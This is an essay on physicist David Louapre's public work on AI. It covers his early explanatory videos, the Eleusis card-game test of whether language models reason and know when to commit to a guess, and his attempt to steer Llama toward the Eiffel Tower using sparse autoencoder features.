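# David Louapre's public views on what AI can do, where it fails and what it risks

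## Louapre's work on AI since 2014, and whether its tone changed after ChatGPT

David Louapre is a French physicist and science communicator known for Science étonnante ("astonishing science"), a blog to which he added a YouTube channel at the start of 2015. He trained at the École normale supérieure, completed a doctorate in theoretical physics at the Perimeter Institute in Canada, and then left academia for industry. An early biography in *Informatics and Digital Creation*, on the French science-outreach site Pixees, describes him as a researcher in the materials industry who calls himself an R&D manager by day and a populariser by night. By the time of an undated Perimeter Institute interview, *David Louapre pursuing scientific outreach through video game development*, he was Scientific Director at the video game company Ubisoft, and his channel had almost 1.5 million subscribers. He now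 works on language models at Hugging Face, a company that hosts and promotes open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The company gains when people find such models useful, which is relevant when reading his recent work.

Louapre has written and spoken about AI since a 2014 blog post on the Turing test. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, after his early explanatory videos and before the experiments on language models that he now publishes himself. There is only limited evidence that ChatGPT changed how he talks about AI, and part of what looks like a change of tone may come from a change of job.

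### Neural networks and language models

Louapre's video introduction to neural networks covers most of the background the later experiments require. Pearltrees' *Le deep learning*, a page of bookmarked links, lists it as number 27 of the Science étonnante series. The video dates from early 2016. Its description links to the AI researcher Yann LeCun's inaugural lecture, given on 4 February that year according to Collège de France's *Le « Deep learning », une révolution en Intelligence artificielle* (2016), and at the end of the video Louapre invites viewers to an event on 16 April. An English translation is on Pixees' *What is peep learning* (2022).

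He begins with a botanist who measures the diameter x and height y of trees. On a graph, the points fall roughly along a straight line, y = ax + b. An algorithm can find the line by varying a and b, which Louapre pictures as two knobs, until the line fits the points. With the knobs fixed, it then uses the line to estimate the height of a new tree from its diameter. This is a simple example of machine learning. In the learning phase the algorithm adjusts numbers to fit examples, and in the prediction phase it applies them to new cases. Louapre adds that "prediction" is perhaps a poor word, since the task is to guess a missing value and has nothing to do with the future.

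An artificial neuron is a function with a few more knobs. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. For three inputs:

y = 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ > θ, and y = 0 otherwise.

The weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and the threshold θ are the knobs. A neural network connects many neurons, so that the outputs of some become the inputs of others, and it can represent relationships far more complicated than a line. But more knobs make the learning phase harder, and the finished function is what Louapre calls a black box, meaning that it may give the right answers but nobody can easily interpret how.

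Deep learning uses networks with many layers of neurons. To explain why this seemed hopeless for a long time, Louapre uses the example of a photograph of 400 by 400 pixels, which already amounts to 160,000 input numbers. Engineers therefore used to write a separate program that reduced the picture to a few dozen informative features. To sort vehicles, it might count the wheels and windows or measure the ratio of width to height, and a small network would work from that list. In deep learning, the raw picture goes straight into a large network, which has to learn the useful features during training. The approach won an international image recognition contest by a wide margin in 2012. Louapre credits better algorithms and faster graphics processors, but most of all he credits data. He points in particular to ImageNet, a Stanford laboratory's collection that by then held more than 15 million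 labelled images.

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. In a talk to their physics laboratory, *Peut-on utiliser ChatGPT dans la recherche scientifique ?*, Odier and Delsart (2023) give the example of a sentence that begins "the mouse is eaten by the". The model assigns a probability of 99.43% to "cat", 0.18% to "snake" and small shares to other words. The program then draws one word at random according to these probabilities, and repeats the step to produce a text. No one has to label the training examples by hand, as people did for ImageNet, because the next word is already in the text and each guess can be checked against it. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion adjustable parameters, which Louapre pictures as knobs.

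A model with only this training continues texts and does not reliably answer questions. Asked for the mass of an electron, it might continue with "What is its charge?", as though it were writing an exercise sheet. Developers turn it into an assistant with further training, in which people write example answers and rank the model's attempts, and with a hidden instruction that sets the context for the conversation. Odier and Delsart stress that this leaves much unsolved. Given the text "Mozart discovered the Americas in", the model proposes 1492 with a probability above 94%. They conclude that GPT has no notion of truth and only produces what is plausible given its training text.

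That conclusion is theirs, and it shouldn't be attributed to Louapre just because he works from the same mechanism. The mechanism doesn't settle the question either, because predicting the next word is the task a model performs, and the network might do it by shallow association or by something closer to working out a problem. Newer systems also do more than the 2023 description covers. In another French presentation for non-specialists, Schiex mentions models that write and run their own Python code, query the web, and go through a problem step by step because developers have trained them heavily to do so. Finding out whether such a system reasons requires testing its behaviour and studying its internal workings, and Louapre has since tried both.

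### From the Turing test to ChatGPT

His early interest in AI followed the news. His Science étonnante blog post on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with an unseen partner and tries to tell whether it is a machine, dates from between late May and mid-July 2014, judging by the posts around it. It opens with the remark that people had been talking a great deal about the test a few weeks earlier. That remark doesn't indicate whether he believed a machine that passed would be thinking. A post from early 2015 starts with the computer Deep Blue beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and he had also made a video about Go by the time of his deep learning video.

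The 2016 video is by far the richest of his early statements, but it can be hard to tell what he thinks from what he is only explaining. In the English version, the algorithm with the botanist's data "turns its knobs until it understands the link between x and y". That algorithm fits a straight line with two adjustable numbers, and Louapre gives no sign of meaning "understands" as a claim about minds. He is using a teacher's shorthand, which is a reason not to read much into the same verb when he applies it to a language model.

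Louapre argues that under the older method, the person who designs the list of features does most of the intelligent work, since that person has to know that wheels and windows matter. Deep learning takes over that part. He says without hedging that the upper layers of a well-trained network contain the essential features and that the algorithm has found them without help. It would discover for itself the concept of a wheel and its importance for telling vehicles apart. His references include a 2014 paper by Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus on visualising what image networks learn, so the claim had research behind it. This is the closest he comes in 2016 to attributing something like understanding to a machine, but the claim is fairly limited, because a network can hold an internal pattern that corresponds to wheels without being able to draw inferences about them. The idea was still present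 in his Eiffel Tower experiment of November 2025, which is about finding such concepts inside a language model.

He is more guarded about comparisons with the brain. He says the learning phase seems quite similar to what happens when the connections between real neurons change in strength, but he reminds viewers that the aim is not to model the brain and that a neural network is a mathematical construct loosely inspired by biology. Networks of the time could have more than a hundred layers and several million neurons, which he calls far from the human brain, with its roughly 100 billion neurons. He does not say whether a bigger network would think.

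Louapre gives most of his opinions at the end of the video, and they are enthusiastic. He is most interested in image generation, which was then new, and his examples are invented bedrooms, manga characters and album covers, his favourite. He hopes he has convinced viewers that deep learning has many fantastic applications, and he is "sure that, a few years from now, this kind of algorithm will be everywhere". The written description also says the technique is revolutionising AI "et bientôt notre quotidien" (and soon our daily life). His prediction was correct, but it was about how widely people would use deep learning, not how intelligent it would become. He had also opened the video by recalling that early AI researchers expected quick success and then found they had underestimated the difficulty.

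Several years later he returned to image generation with a video on diffusion methods, which produce a picture by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. He introduces it on Science étonnante in one sentence, as an explanation of some of the principles behind these algorithms. The post appears some way after one about the James Webb space telescope's performance, so it dates from the second half of 2022 at the earliest and could have come before or after ChatGPT's release.

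By 2023 he had also tried a language model himself. Odier and Delsart include a text about silver unicorns that Louapre obtained from GPT-3 in the "playground", OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models. The example does not show what he thought of the result. His video on how ChatGPT works is reportedly titled *Ce qui se cache derrière le fonctionnement de ChatGPT* ("What lies behind the workings of ChatGPT"), but no dated record confirms the title or the release, so it cannot count as evidence of his tone. No dated statement has been found from the first two years after ChatGPT in which he gives an opinion on whether language models reason or understand.

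The Perimeter Institute interview probably dates from those years or shortly after, since in it Louapre describes his work at Ubisoft as bringing science and AI, "in particular, large language models", into the mechanics of games. He does not discuss what the models can or cannot do. He says games appeal to him as a teacher because players must make choices and act on them, which he thinks teaches people to solve problems and reason as scientists do. He applied much the same idea to language models in the Eleusis benchmark, which he published in February 2026.

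### Before and after November 2022

Louapre's subject and role have changed, but the record does not show a change in how worried or confident he is.

The change in subject is the easiest to document. In 2016 Louapre's account of deep learning touched on language only briefly, through programs that write one-sentence captions for pictures. Ten years later, his Hugging Face profile lists large language models (LLMs) first among his interests, followed by mechanistic interpretability (the study of what a network computes internally), games and education. ChatGPT must have contributed to this change, but it drew nearly everyone who explained science in France to the subject. In January 2024 *Derrière les modèles massifs de langage*, by the mathematician and columnist Jean-Paul Delahaye (2024), also introduced LLMs to general readers and described a qualitative leap in AI. Louapre had taken up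 the Turing test when it was in the news in 2014, so one would expect him to take up language models in 2023.

Neither Louapre's 2016 video nor his Perimeter interview contains a warning about AI, so there is little to compare on how worried he was. In the video, he concedes that image recognition sometimes fails and jokes about the details of private life that people post on Facebook. He also mentions that a self-driving car has to tell a crumpled paper bag from a rock, but he presents this as a reason why image recognition is useful. The lack of a warning in the interview is weak evidence that his level of concern stayed the same, because the institute was asking a former student about his career, which gave him little occasion to talk about danger.

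The case for a change in confidence has a similar gap. In a sentence from 2016, he is sure that deep learning will be everywhere. A fair comparison would need a similar forecast from after 2022, about how far language models will spread or how capable they will become, but neither the interview nor the profile contains one. His recent experiments can't replace such a forecast because they measure what particular models do now. Someone could be cautious about those measurements and still be as optimistic about the technology as he was in 2016.

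Louapre has gone from explaining other people's AI research to doing his own, which may account for much of the impression that his tone has shifted. The four papers he listed under the 2016 video were all by other people, and he sent viewers who wanted to know more to lectures by LeCun and by Fei-Fei Li, one of the pioneers of ImageNet. With Eleusis, he designs the test and has to defend the result himself. He already had research experience from his doctorate and his years in industrial R&D, and a video from 2022 or soon after, announced on Science étonnante, is about a publication of his own with the researcher Stuart Bartlett. Around the start of 2022 he had also written a program to solve a puzzle automatically and made a video about it. Doing research on AI was new, however, and judging by the dates of his two main experiments, he started about three years after ChatGPT came out, with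 the job at Ubisoft in between.

A populariser with fifteen minutes to explain a field can state its settled results confidently, but an experimenter has to report how many trials he ran and what else might explain the outcome. If Louapre sounds more careful about language models in 2026 than he did about image recognition in 2016, he may have changed his mind, but it could also be because he has started to publish his own measurements.

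## Can language models reason like scientists? The Eleusis experiment

Louapre's fullest test of whether LLMs can reason uses a card game. In *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?* (2026), he had 12 models search for hidden rules by experiment. He concluded that, besides finding the right rule, models need metacognition, the ability to judge how much they know and therefore when they know enough to act.

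### The game

Eleusis is a card game that Robert Abbott invented in the 1950s. One player makes up a secret rule about which cards are allowed, and the others try to discover it by playing cards and seeing which ones the rule-maker accepts. The rule stands for a law of nature and each card for an experiment. Louapre considers the game closer to scientific work than many reasoning tests because players have to choose what evidence to collect and decide when they have enough. Those tests give a model fixed evidence and ask for one answer.

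His version has a single player. The model holds 12 cards from a double pack and plays one each turn, and a program either adds the card to the main line or rejects it. There are 26 secret rules. Some are as simple as "only red cards", while others depend on earlier cards, such as a rule that the rank may not fall after a red card or rise after a black one. Each model plays every rule three times with different deals, which makes 78 rounds, and a round lasts at most 30 turns. A model that finds the rule scores

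score = (31 − turns elapsed) − 2 × wrong guesses.

A correct guess on turn 10, after one earlier mistake, earns 31 − 10 − 2 = 19 points. The round ends if wrong guesses reduce the score to zero. Nobody could average 30, because that would mean knowing every rule on the first turn.

Each turn, the model sees all the accepted and rejected cards, its hand, its wrong guesses and its reasoning from the previous three turns. It must return a short summary of its reasoning, a card to play, its best hypothesis, its confidence in that hypothesis from 0 to 10 (7 means a 70% chance of being right) and a decision on whether to guess formally. Because the model gives a hypothesis even on turns when it doesn't formally guess, Louapre can see when it first found the rule.

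People and models can word the same rule in many ways, so a separate LLM translates each hypothesis into Python code. A program then plays out 100 random continuations of the game, each up to 40 turns long, and tests all 52 cards at every turn. If the hypothesis and the secret rule accept the same cards every time, the hypothesis counts as correct. For example, if the rule is "same colour as the previous card" and the first card was red, only red cards can follow. "Only red cards" is therefore a fair answer, and the method counts it as correct. The weak point is the translation, since an error there could cause a right answer to be marked wrong.

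### What the models found

Louapre soon added GPT 5.2 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, bringing the total to 15. This total counts Gemini 3 Flash twice because he ran it at two reasoning settings. He had added the three models by 27 February 2026, when François (2026) presented the experiment in *L'IA peut-elle jouer à la science ?* and listed DeepSeek V3.2 among the models.

In the extended version, Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first with an average of 17.3 points per round. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 17.0, and Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 16.2. With only 78 rounds per model, the gap between the top two is probably too small to show that one is better. OpenAI's GPT 5.2 Pro solved 97% of its rounds, more than any other model, but finished fifth on points. It waited an average of 4.6 turns between finding the rule and guessing it.

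To separate finding a rule from deciding when to announce it, Louapre rescored the same games with no penalty for wrong guesses. Under this "no-stakes" score, a model gets credit on the first turn that its stated hypothesis is correct. Claude Opus 4.5 rises from 17.0 to 20.5. GPT 5.2 Pro gains more than 6 points, the most of any model, rising from a little over 15 to above 21 and passing Claude Opus 4.5. Louapre writes that the rescoring doesn't greatly change the ranking, but it clearly does for GPT 5.2 Pro. The no-stakes score is only an estimate, because the models played under the ordinary rules and might have played differently without the penalty.

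The results by difficulty are more informative about reasoning than the overall scores. Louapre sorted the rules into four groups by the complexity of the code that implements them. The table gives the share of rounds that six of the original 12 models solved in the simplest and most complex groups.

| Model | Weights | Average score | Solved, simplest rules | Solved, most complex rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
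| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 17.0 | 96% | 52% |
| Kimi K2 | Open | 16.2 | 100% | 38% |
| GLM 4.7 | Open | 15.6 | 100% | 33% |
| GPT 5.2 High | Closed | 15.1 | 100% | 81% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 13.3 | 92% | 14% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Closed | 11–12 | 79% | 10% |

Louapre defines inductive reasoning here as the ability to find the correct rule, and by that definition all 12 models have it, to very different degrees. They all found "only red cards" every time. They found the hardest rule, that ranks must come in pairs, in 8% of attempts. A rule's difficulty depends on its familiarity as well as its complexity. Models find "only face cards" more easily than "only aces, twos and threes", although the code for both rules is equally complex. They average 25 points on "only spades" and 20 on "no spades", although logically the two should be equally difficult.

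Louapre also concludes that open-weight models are "viable contenders" for scientific reasoning tasks. Kimi K2 and GLM 4.7 outscored GPT 5.2 High, and DeepSeek V3.2 tied with it. But GPT 5.2 High found more than twice as many of the complex rules as Kimi K2 or GLM 4.7, and fell behind them because it waited too long to guess. A laboratory that cared more about getting the answer than about a few turns of delay would prefer GPT 5.2 High. The comparison depends heavily on how much Louapre chose to penalize delay. His employer, Hugging Face, also has an interest in the result.

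Louapre describes how models sometimes invent rules that are too complicated. In a game where the secret rule was that ranks come in pairs, the accepted cards were 6♠ 6♦ 9♠ 9♦ 7♠ 7♦ 9♠. Claude Haiku 4.5 proposed that odd positions must hold spades and even positions diamonds, that each pair must match in rank, and that no rank can appear more than twice. This hypothesis includes the correct rule but adds a pattern of suits that had arisen by chance. A worse fault, which Louapre doesn't mention, is that the last condition contradicts the accepted cards, three of which are nines.

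Only some of the models tended to overcomplicate, however. Louapre divided the complexity of each hypothesis by that of the true rule, and the median ratio was about 1.0 for nine of the 12 models. It was 1.32 for GPT OSS 120B, OpenAI's larger open-weight model, and 1.15 for the smaller GPT OSS 20B.

He sums up the differences in behaviour as three "scientist personalities". The GPT 5.2 models are cautious, so they are rarely wrong but slow to publish. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek R1 are bold and often have to retract. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro are balanced. These labels summarise averages from one game with one prompt, and may not describe how the models behave elsewhere.

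### When it pays to guess

Suppose a model believes with probability p that its hypothesis is right. If it guesses now and is right, it saves the 1 point that another turn would cost. If it is wrong, it loses 2 points. The expected gain from guessing is

p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2,

which is positive when p is above 2/3. A model whose confidence is accurate should therefore guess once it is more than about 67% sure. At 80%, it can expect to gain 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 points.

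The models are poorly calibrated, meaning their stated confidence doesn't match how often they are right. Louapre found that when models report 80% confidence, they are often right closer to 20% of the time. A guess that seems worth making then has an expected score of 0.2 − 1.6 = −1.4 points. Most models partly compensate by guessing only when they report a confidence of 8 or more. Gemini 3 Flash, at its low reasoning setting, guesses only a third of the time even when it reports 9.

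The 20% figure counts turns, not rounds. A correct guess ends a round, while a stuck model can keep stating wrong hypotheses for many turns. For example, a model might report 80% confidence once in each of eight easy rounds and be right every time, then report 80% on 16 turns in each of two hard rounds and always be wrong. It would be right on 8 turns out of 40, or 20%, despite solving eight rounds out of ten. It would still be overconfident, because repeated failure should have made it less sure, but its first confident hypothesis in a round would usually be correct. Louapre warns about a similar effect in his data on the length of the models' reasoning, where later turns come only from harder games, but he doesn't apply the warning to calibration.

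Louapre's statement that "all models are clearly overconfident" also conflicts with his results for GPT 5.2 Pro, which he describes as remarkably close to perfect calibration at high confidence and slightly underconfident at levels 8 and 9. The statement was accurate for the first 12 models, since even the best calibrated of them, GPT 5.2 High, was a little overconfident. Louapre kept the statement when he added GPT 5.2 Pro.

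The 67% threshold only compares guessing now with guessing one turn later. If the model would otherwise wait k turns, a correct guess now saves k points and the threshold becomes 2/(k + 2), which is 50% for two turns and 33% for four. The calculation also assumes that waiting always exposes a mistaken hypothesis. If one more card has only an even chance of doing so, the model will often make the same wrong guess a turn later, and the one-turn threshold falls to 50%. A low score raises the threshold, since a wrong guess can then end the round. A well-calibrated player should probably still guess earlier than Louapre's figure implies, at least early in a round, which makes GPT 5.2 Pro's long waits look even worse.

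Louapre combines haste and delay into a "boldness index", twice the number of failed guesses per round minus the number of turns a model waits once it has the right rule. For GPT 5.2 Pro it is 2 × 0.13 − 4.6 = −4.3, which is very cautious. He says that models near zero perform as well as their inductive ability permits, but this doesn't follow, because losses from haste and delay offset each other in the index but add up in the score. DeepSeek V3.2 makes 1.2 failed guesses and waits 2.2 turns, so its index is 2.4 − 2.2 = +0.2, close to perfect balance. Yet at two points per failed guess and one per turn of delay, it loses 4.6 points per round, nearly as much as GPT 5.2 Pro's 4.9.

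The same problem affects his target of about 0.5 failed guesses per round, which he derives from the penalties of 2 points for a failed guess and 1 point for a turn of delay. These penalties only make one failed guess as bad as two turns of waiting. The best number of failed guesses also depends on how many turns of waiting it takes to avoid one, which will vary with the rules and the player. With easy rules, the best number could be close to zero.

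A model can be right to wait before guessing, even when it has the correct rule in mind. If it finds the rule after three cards and several other rules fit equally well, it should collect more evidence. Louapre's measure of caution counts those turns as losses because it is calculated with the knowledge that the rule was correct, which the player didn't have.

His central claim survives these objections, mainly because of GPT 5.2 Pro. It finds nearly every rule and is usually right when it reports high confidence, but it still delays committing to an answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) draws on psychologists' division of metacognition into monitoring (assessing one's own thinking) and control (using that assessment to decide what to do next). A model may have good information about the quality of its answer but not reliably act on it. GPT 5.2 Pro seems to monitor itself well and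 control itself poorly. Gemini 3 Flash at its low setting does the opposite, overstating its confidence but holding back enough to compensate. Judging when to commit is therefore a separate ability from inductive reasoning, and good calibration alone isn't enough for it.

### The limits of the experiment

The most serious limit Louapre admits is the lack of a human baseline. Without scores from people playing the same deals, nobody can tell whether 17 points is impressive or whether people would be just as overconfident. The comparison is feasible, since researchers have had both people and models play a collaborative version of Battleship, according to Scientific American's *Scientists make AI play Battleship to help it do science better*.

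He also acknowledges that 26 rules cannot cover scientific reasoning and that three deals per rule leave some of his estimates noisy. The rules are fixed and the feedback is never wrong, whereas scientists have to deal with faulty instruments and causes that nobody has thought to measure.

He used a single prompt, so he couldn't tell whether different instructions would fix the models' timing. He suggests that prompting or further training might adjust the threshold at which a model commits. Later work gives this idea some support. *Metacognition in LLMs*, a review from July 2026, describes findings on calibration as mixed and dependent on the task, but reports that both prompting and training can make models express their uncertainty more faithfully. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) tested agents on unanswerable questions, such as stock price forecasts. The agents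 declined to answer the bare question but committed to an answer when it came with a professional-looking panel of indicators, even a fabricated one. Training a small model on 540 artificial examples about dice, coins and timers taught it to hold back on the financial forecasts while still answering questions that had answers, though rewording the prompt could undo the improvement.

Louapre recorded the models' guesses but did not analyse how they chose their experiments. They may have shown confirmation bias by preferring cards that fit their current hypothesis. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) cites his work and examines this question with a different game. For example, a model sees three vertebrates and has to discover that the rule is "animals". If its hypothesis is "vertebrates" and it proposes only more vertebrates, the answer will always be yes. To learn that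 the rule is broader, it has to propose something that isn't a vertebrate, such as an insect.

The best of their 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat, solved 75 of its 100 games, and 27% of its tests were confirming ones. For models without extended reasoning, the share was 66% to 82%. Models with more confirmation bias solved fewer games, with a correlation of −0.78. The pattern also held across the 1,200 individual games when the researchers allowed for differences between models, though this doesn't prove that better testing caused the success. Confirmation bias may help explain the overcomplicated hypotheses in Eleusis, which are often too narrow in the same way. Claude Haiku 4.5 could have disproved its theory about spades and diamonds by completing a pair with a heart, if it held one of the right rank.

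### Newer models and the proofs of 2026

The models in Louapre's test date mostly from late 2025, and newer ones have since overtaken them. There appears to be no published rerun of Eleusis on newer models, so his rankings describe an older generation. The closest recent evidence comes from harder games. *CausalGame*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, had 29 leading agents design experiments in 14 settings with noisy measurements, biased samples and hidden causes, and found that they consistently failed at the causal reasoning required. *SciGame* (October 2026) compares how models do from prior knowledge alone, from fixed observations and from experiments they choose themselves. This would help show whether a failure comes from poor inference or from poor choice of evidence, which Eleusis does not separate.

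In mathematics, AI has gone far beyond what a card game could measure. OpenAI released 372 results on 6 October 2026. According to Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026), they include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well efficient algorithms can approximate the answers to hard optimisation problems. Another result, L = BPL, establishes that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. In November Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI and written as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it a day later, after several independent checking programs had accepted it (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

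These results leave little doubt that AI can reason at a very high level, at least in deduction, but they provide much less evidence about metacognition. When a model writes a proof in Lean, the checker accepts or rejects it, so the mathematician doesn't have to trust the model's confidence, and a failed attempt wastes only computing time. This is close to Louapre's no-stakes condition, in which only finding the answer counts.

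So the proofs don't contradict his claim that knowing when to commit is a separate skill. But they weaken his broader conclusion that models need this skill to truly assist with science, because models have made major contributions to mathematics even though no one has shown that they have it. The conclusion is more convincing for laboratory work, where experiments cost money and no program can certify the answer. It also applies to part of the October release. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the company has formalised many of the proofs in Lean, but not all. Readers have to judge for themselves whether the other proofs are sound, and it would help them to know how often the model presents a false proof as finished.

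## Finding and steering concepts inside a model: the Eiffel Tower experiment

The Eleusis results come from watching how models play. Three months earlier, in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) changed the internal computations of a small open-weight model to make it bring up the Eiffel Tower in its answers, without mentioning the tower in the prompt or retraining the model. The method worked, but not nearly as well as telling the model to mention the tower.

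### Golden Gate Claude

Louapre was trying to reproduce a demonstration by Anthropic. In May 2024 the company put a version of its model Claude 3 Sonnet online for 24 hours that kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, if a user asked how to spend $10, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. If asked for a love story, it would write about a car that couldn't wait to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic's researchers had found a pattern in the model's activations associated with the bridge and strengthened it. They had not told the model to talk about the bridge or trained it further on texts about it.

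Louapre knew of no public reproduction. He decided to attempt one on an open model and chose the Eiffel Tower because he lives in Paris.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

An LLM splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers, called its activations, which Louapre writes as xˡ for layer l. A single number rarely means much, so researchers look for directions, which are particular combinations of the numbers, and assume that many concepts correspond to a direction. A model can hold more directions than there are numbers in the list because the directions can overlap slightly.

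A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that tries to recover them. Its encoder E converts the activations x into a much longer list of feature activations f₁, f₂, and so on. Its decoder D then tries to rebuild x from them:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here d₁, d₂, … are the columns of D, one direction per feature, and b is a constant. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the research behind Golden Gate Claude, trained their SAEs to minimise

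‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises feature activity, so the SAE learns to represent each token with only a few features. Fewer than 300 features were active on an average token in Anthropic's SAEs, the largest of which had about 34 million.

The SAE is trained without a list of concepts to find, so its features have no names. A person or another LLM reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and proposes a label, which may be wrong.

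### Adding and clamping

To steer the model, Louapre takes a feature's column of D, scales it to length 1 and calls it v. The basic method adds a multiple of v to the activations at every token:

xˡ → xˡ + αv.

The coefficient α sets the strength. Anthropic used a different method, clamping, which sets the feature to a fixed value whatever its value was before. If the feature's current activation is f, clamping it to α amounts to

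xˡ → xˡ + (α − f)v.

If the feature is at 1, clamping it to 8 adds 7v to the activations, whereas adding 8v brings the feature to about 9. If the feature is already at 10, clamping lowers it to 8, while adding 8v raises it to about 18. When the feature is inactive, the two methods do the same thing.

### The experiment

Louapre used Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. Other researchers had published SAEs for seven of those layers. He searched for Eiffel Tower features on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring such features, and chose layer 15 because researchers generally expect the middle layers to hold the more abstract concepts. Only one feature there, number 21576, clearly referred to the tower. Its highest recorded activation was 4.77.

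For scoring, he followed a benchmark that Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, had introduced that January. Another LLM, in his case OpenAI's GPT-OSS, gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks a, b and c:

3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c), or 0 if any mark is 0.

An answer that follows the instruction in perfect English but never mentions the tower scores 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. With the ordinary average, no steering would have been the best setting.

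To choose the steering strength, α, Louapre first measured the typical length of the activation vectors, which grows roughly in line with the layer number and is about 15 at layer 15. He reasoned that the added vector shouldn't be longer than that, and tried a range of values on 50 everyday instructions. Below α = 5, almost nothing changed. Between 5 and 10, the tower began to appear in the answers, while fluency and instruction following fell abruptly. At higher values, the model produced strings such as "E E E E E". The best value was 8.5, a little over half the typical length.

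The best value of α also depended on the question. When the model was asked who it was, its answer at α = 8 described it as a large metal structure, and its answer at 11 was repetitive gibberish. When it was asked for business ideas, its answer showed no obvious effect at 8 but clearly mentioned the tower at 11.

Louapre then compared steering at 8.5 with an unsteered model prompted to refer to the Eiffel Tower in every response. On 400 new instructions, the steered model averaged 1.03 for including the concept, 1.35 for following instructions and 0.78 for fluency. The prompted model scored 1.55 for fluency. Overall, steering scored 0.44 out of 2 and prompting scored 1.67.

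The average of 0.44 means that at least 56% of the steered answers got a zero on at least one of the three marks, because any answer without a zero scores at least 1 overall. Louapre mentions a failure rate of about 20% in his plans for future work, presumably for the improved versions he tried next.

He made three changes. Clamping the feature at 8.5 increased mentions of the tower without harming the other scores. Lowering the randomness of the output and penalising repeated words made the text more fluent, but he changed both settings together, so their separate effects are unknown. He also steered several features at once. He had found 19 for the Eiffel Tower across the seven layers, and he used an automatic search to tune two of them, then eight. This barely improved on steering a single feature. Even with all three changes, steering worked less well than prompting.

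### Why steering was harder than expected

Louapre concludes that steering with SAEs is harder than he expected, mainly because the useful range of strengths is so narrow. Steering strong enough to make the model mention the tower also disrupts the rest of its computation. He is puzzled that Anthropic could clamp features to between 5 and 10 times their highest recorded activation. For his feature that would mean values of roughly 25 to 50, and he got gibberish almost every time he went above 20.

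Part of the answer may be that these multiples aren't comparable between models. Ten times 4.77 is about three times the length of Llama's whole activation vector at layer 15. If the bridge feature's maximum was much smaller relative to Claude's activations, ten times that maximum could still have been a moderate change. Anthropic has not published enough about the model for anyone to check. Louapre also wonders whether Claude's greater size or a particularly suitable feature made the difference.

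He offers two explanations for the advantage of clamping. It may prevent excessive activations when the text already mentions the tower, or it may counteract "suppressor" features that push the concept back down. He compares the second possibility to negative feedback in biology, and suggests studying answers in which the model says it is the Eiffel Tower and then takes it back. The first explanation seems more likely, because an SAE's feature activations are never negative, so clamping can't push harder than adding the same amount. Any suppression in later layers would also happen after the clamp at layer 15. The second explanation would work only if Louapre measured the feature's current value in some other way that allows it to fall below zero, and his article doesn't give his clamping formula.

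He suggests that using several features gave disappointing results because the features were redundant, since those at layers 15 and 19 respond to many of the same texts. He also says the search may have missed the best combination because the scores were so noisy. The judge may also have lowered the scores, since it sometimes did not count Paris or a large metal structure as a reference to the tower.

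### AxBench and the later replies

One landmark in one small model is a narrow basis for judging the method. Wu and colleagues had tested 500 concepts on two of Google's Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Prompting averaged 0.894 and LoRA, a form of further training that takes little compute, averaged 0.615. SAEs averaged 0.165, below the 0.239 of a very simple steering method. That method's direction is the average activations on texts that contain a concept minus the average on texts that don't.

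Louapre calls his own results less discouraging than these, but warns that the models, concepts and SAEs all differ. His advantage is smaller when steering is measured relative to prompting. His basic steering reached 26% of the prompting score, compared with 18% in AxBench. Prompting scored nearly twice as high in his test as in AxBench, so the Eiffel Tower may be easy to work into an answer, or his judge may have been more generous.

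The two studies' results also differ on clamping, which nearly halved the SAE score in AxBench, from 0.165 to 0.088, but most of that loss came from the smaller model. In the 9-billion-parameter model, which is closer in size to Louapre's Llama, clamping scored 0.120 and adding scored 0.140 at the later of the two layers tested.

Wu and colleagues partly blame their poor SAE results on bad labels. Steering with a mislabelled feature will fail even when the feature has a strong and consistent effect. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tested this idea by using labelled data to choose features. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site where users tag questions by topic, and looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag, such as "baseball", but rarely on others. They kept only the best matches and tuned the strength for each. Clamping these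 features in the larger Gemma model gave scores close to AxBench's LoRA result, which suggests that Louapre was right that clamping can work well.

Jørgensen and Hansen say in their paper's subtitle that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines", but prompting still beat them. The LoRA score also comes from AxBench's concepts, not the ones they selected. Prompting did better on their concepts than on AxBench's, so simpler labels probably account for some of the improvement. But SAE steering nearly caught up with prompting when they counted only how well the answers included the concept, which is a good reply to this objection. Poor labels therefore explain much of AxBench's result, though probably not all of it.

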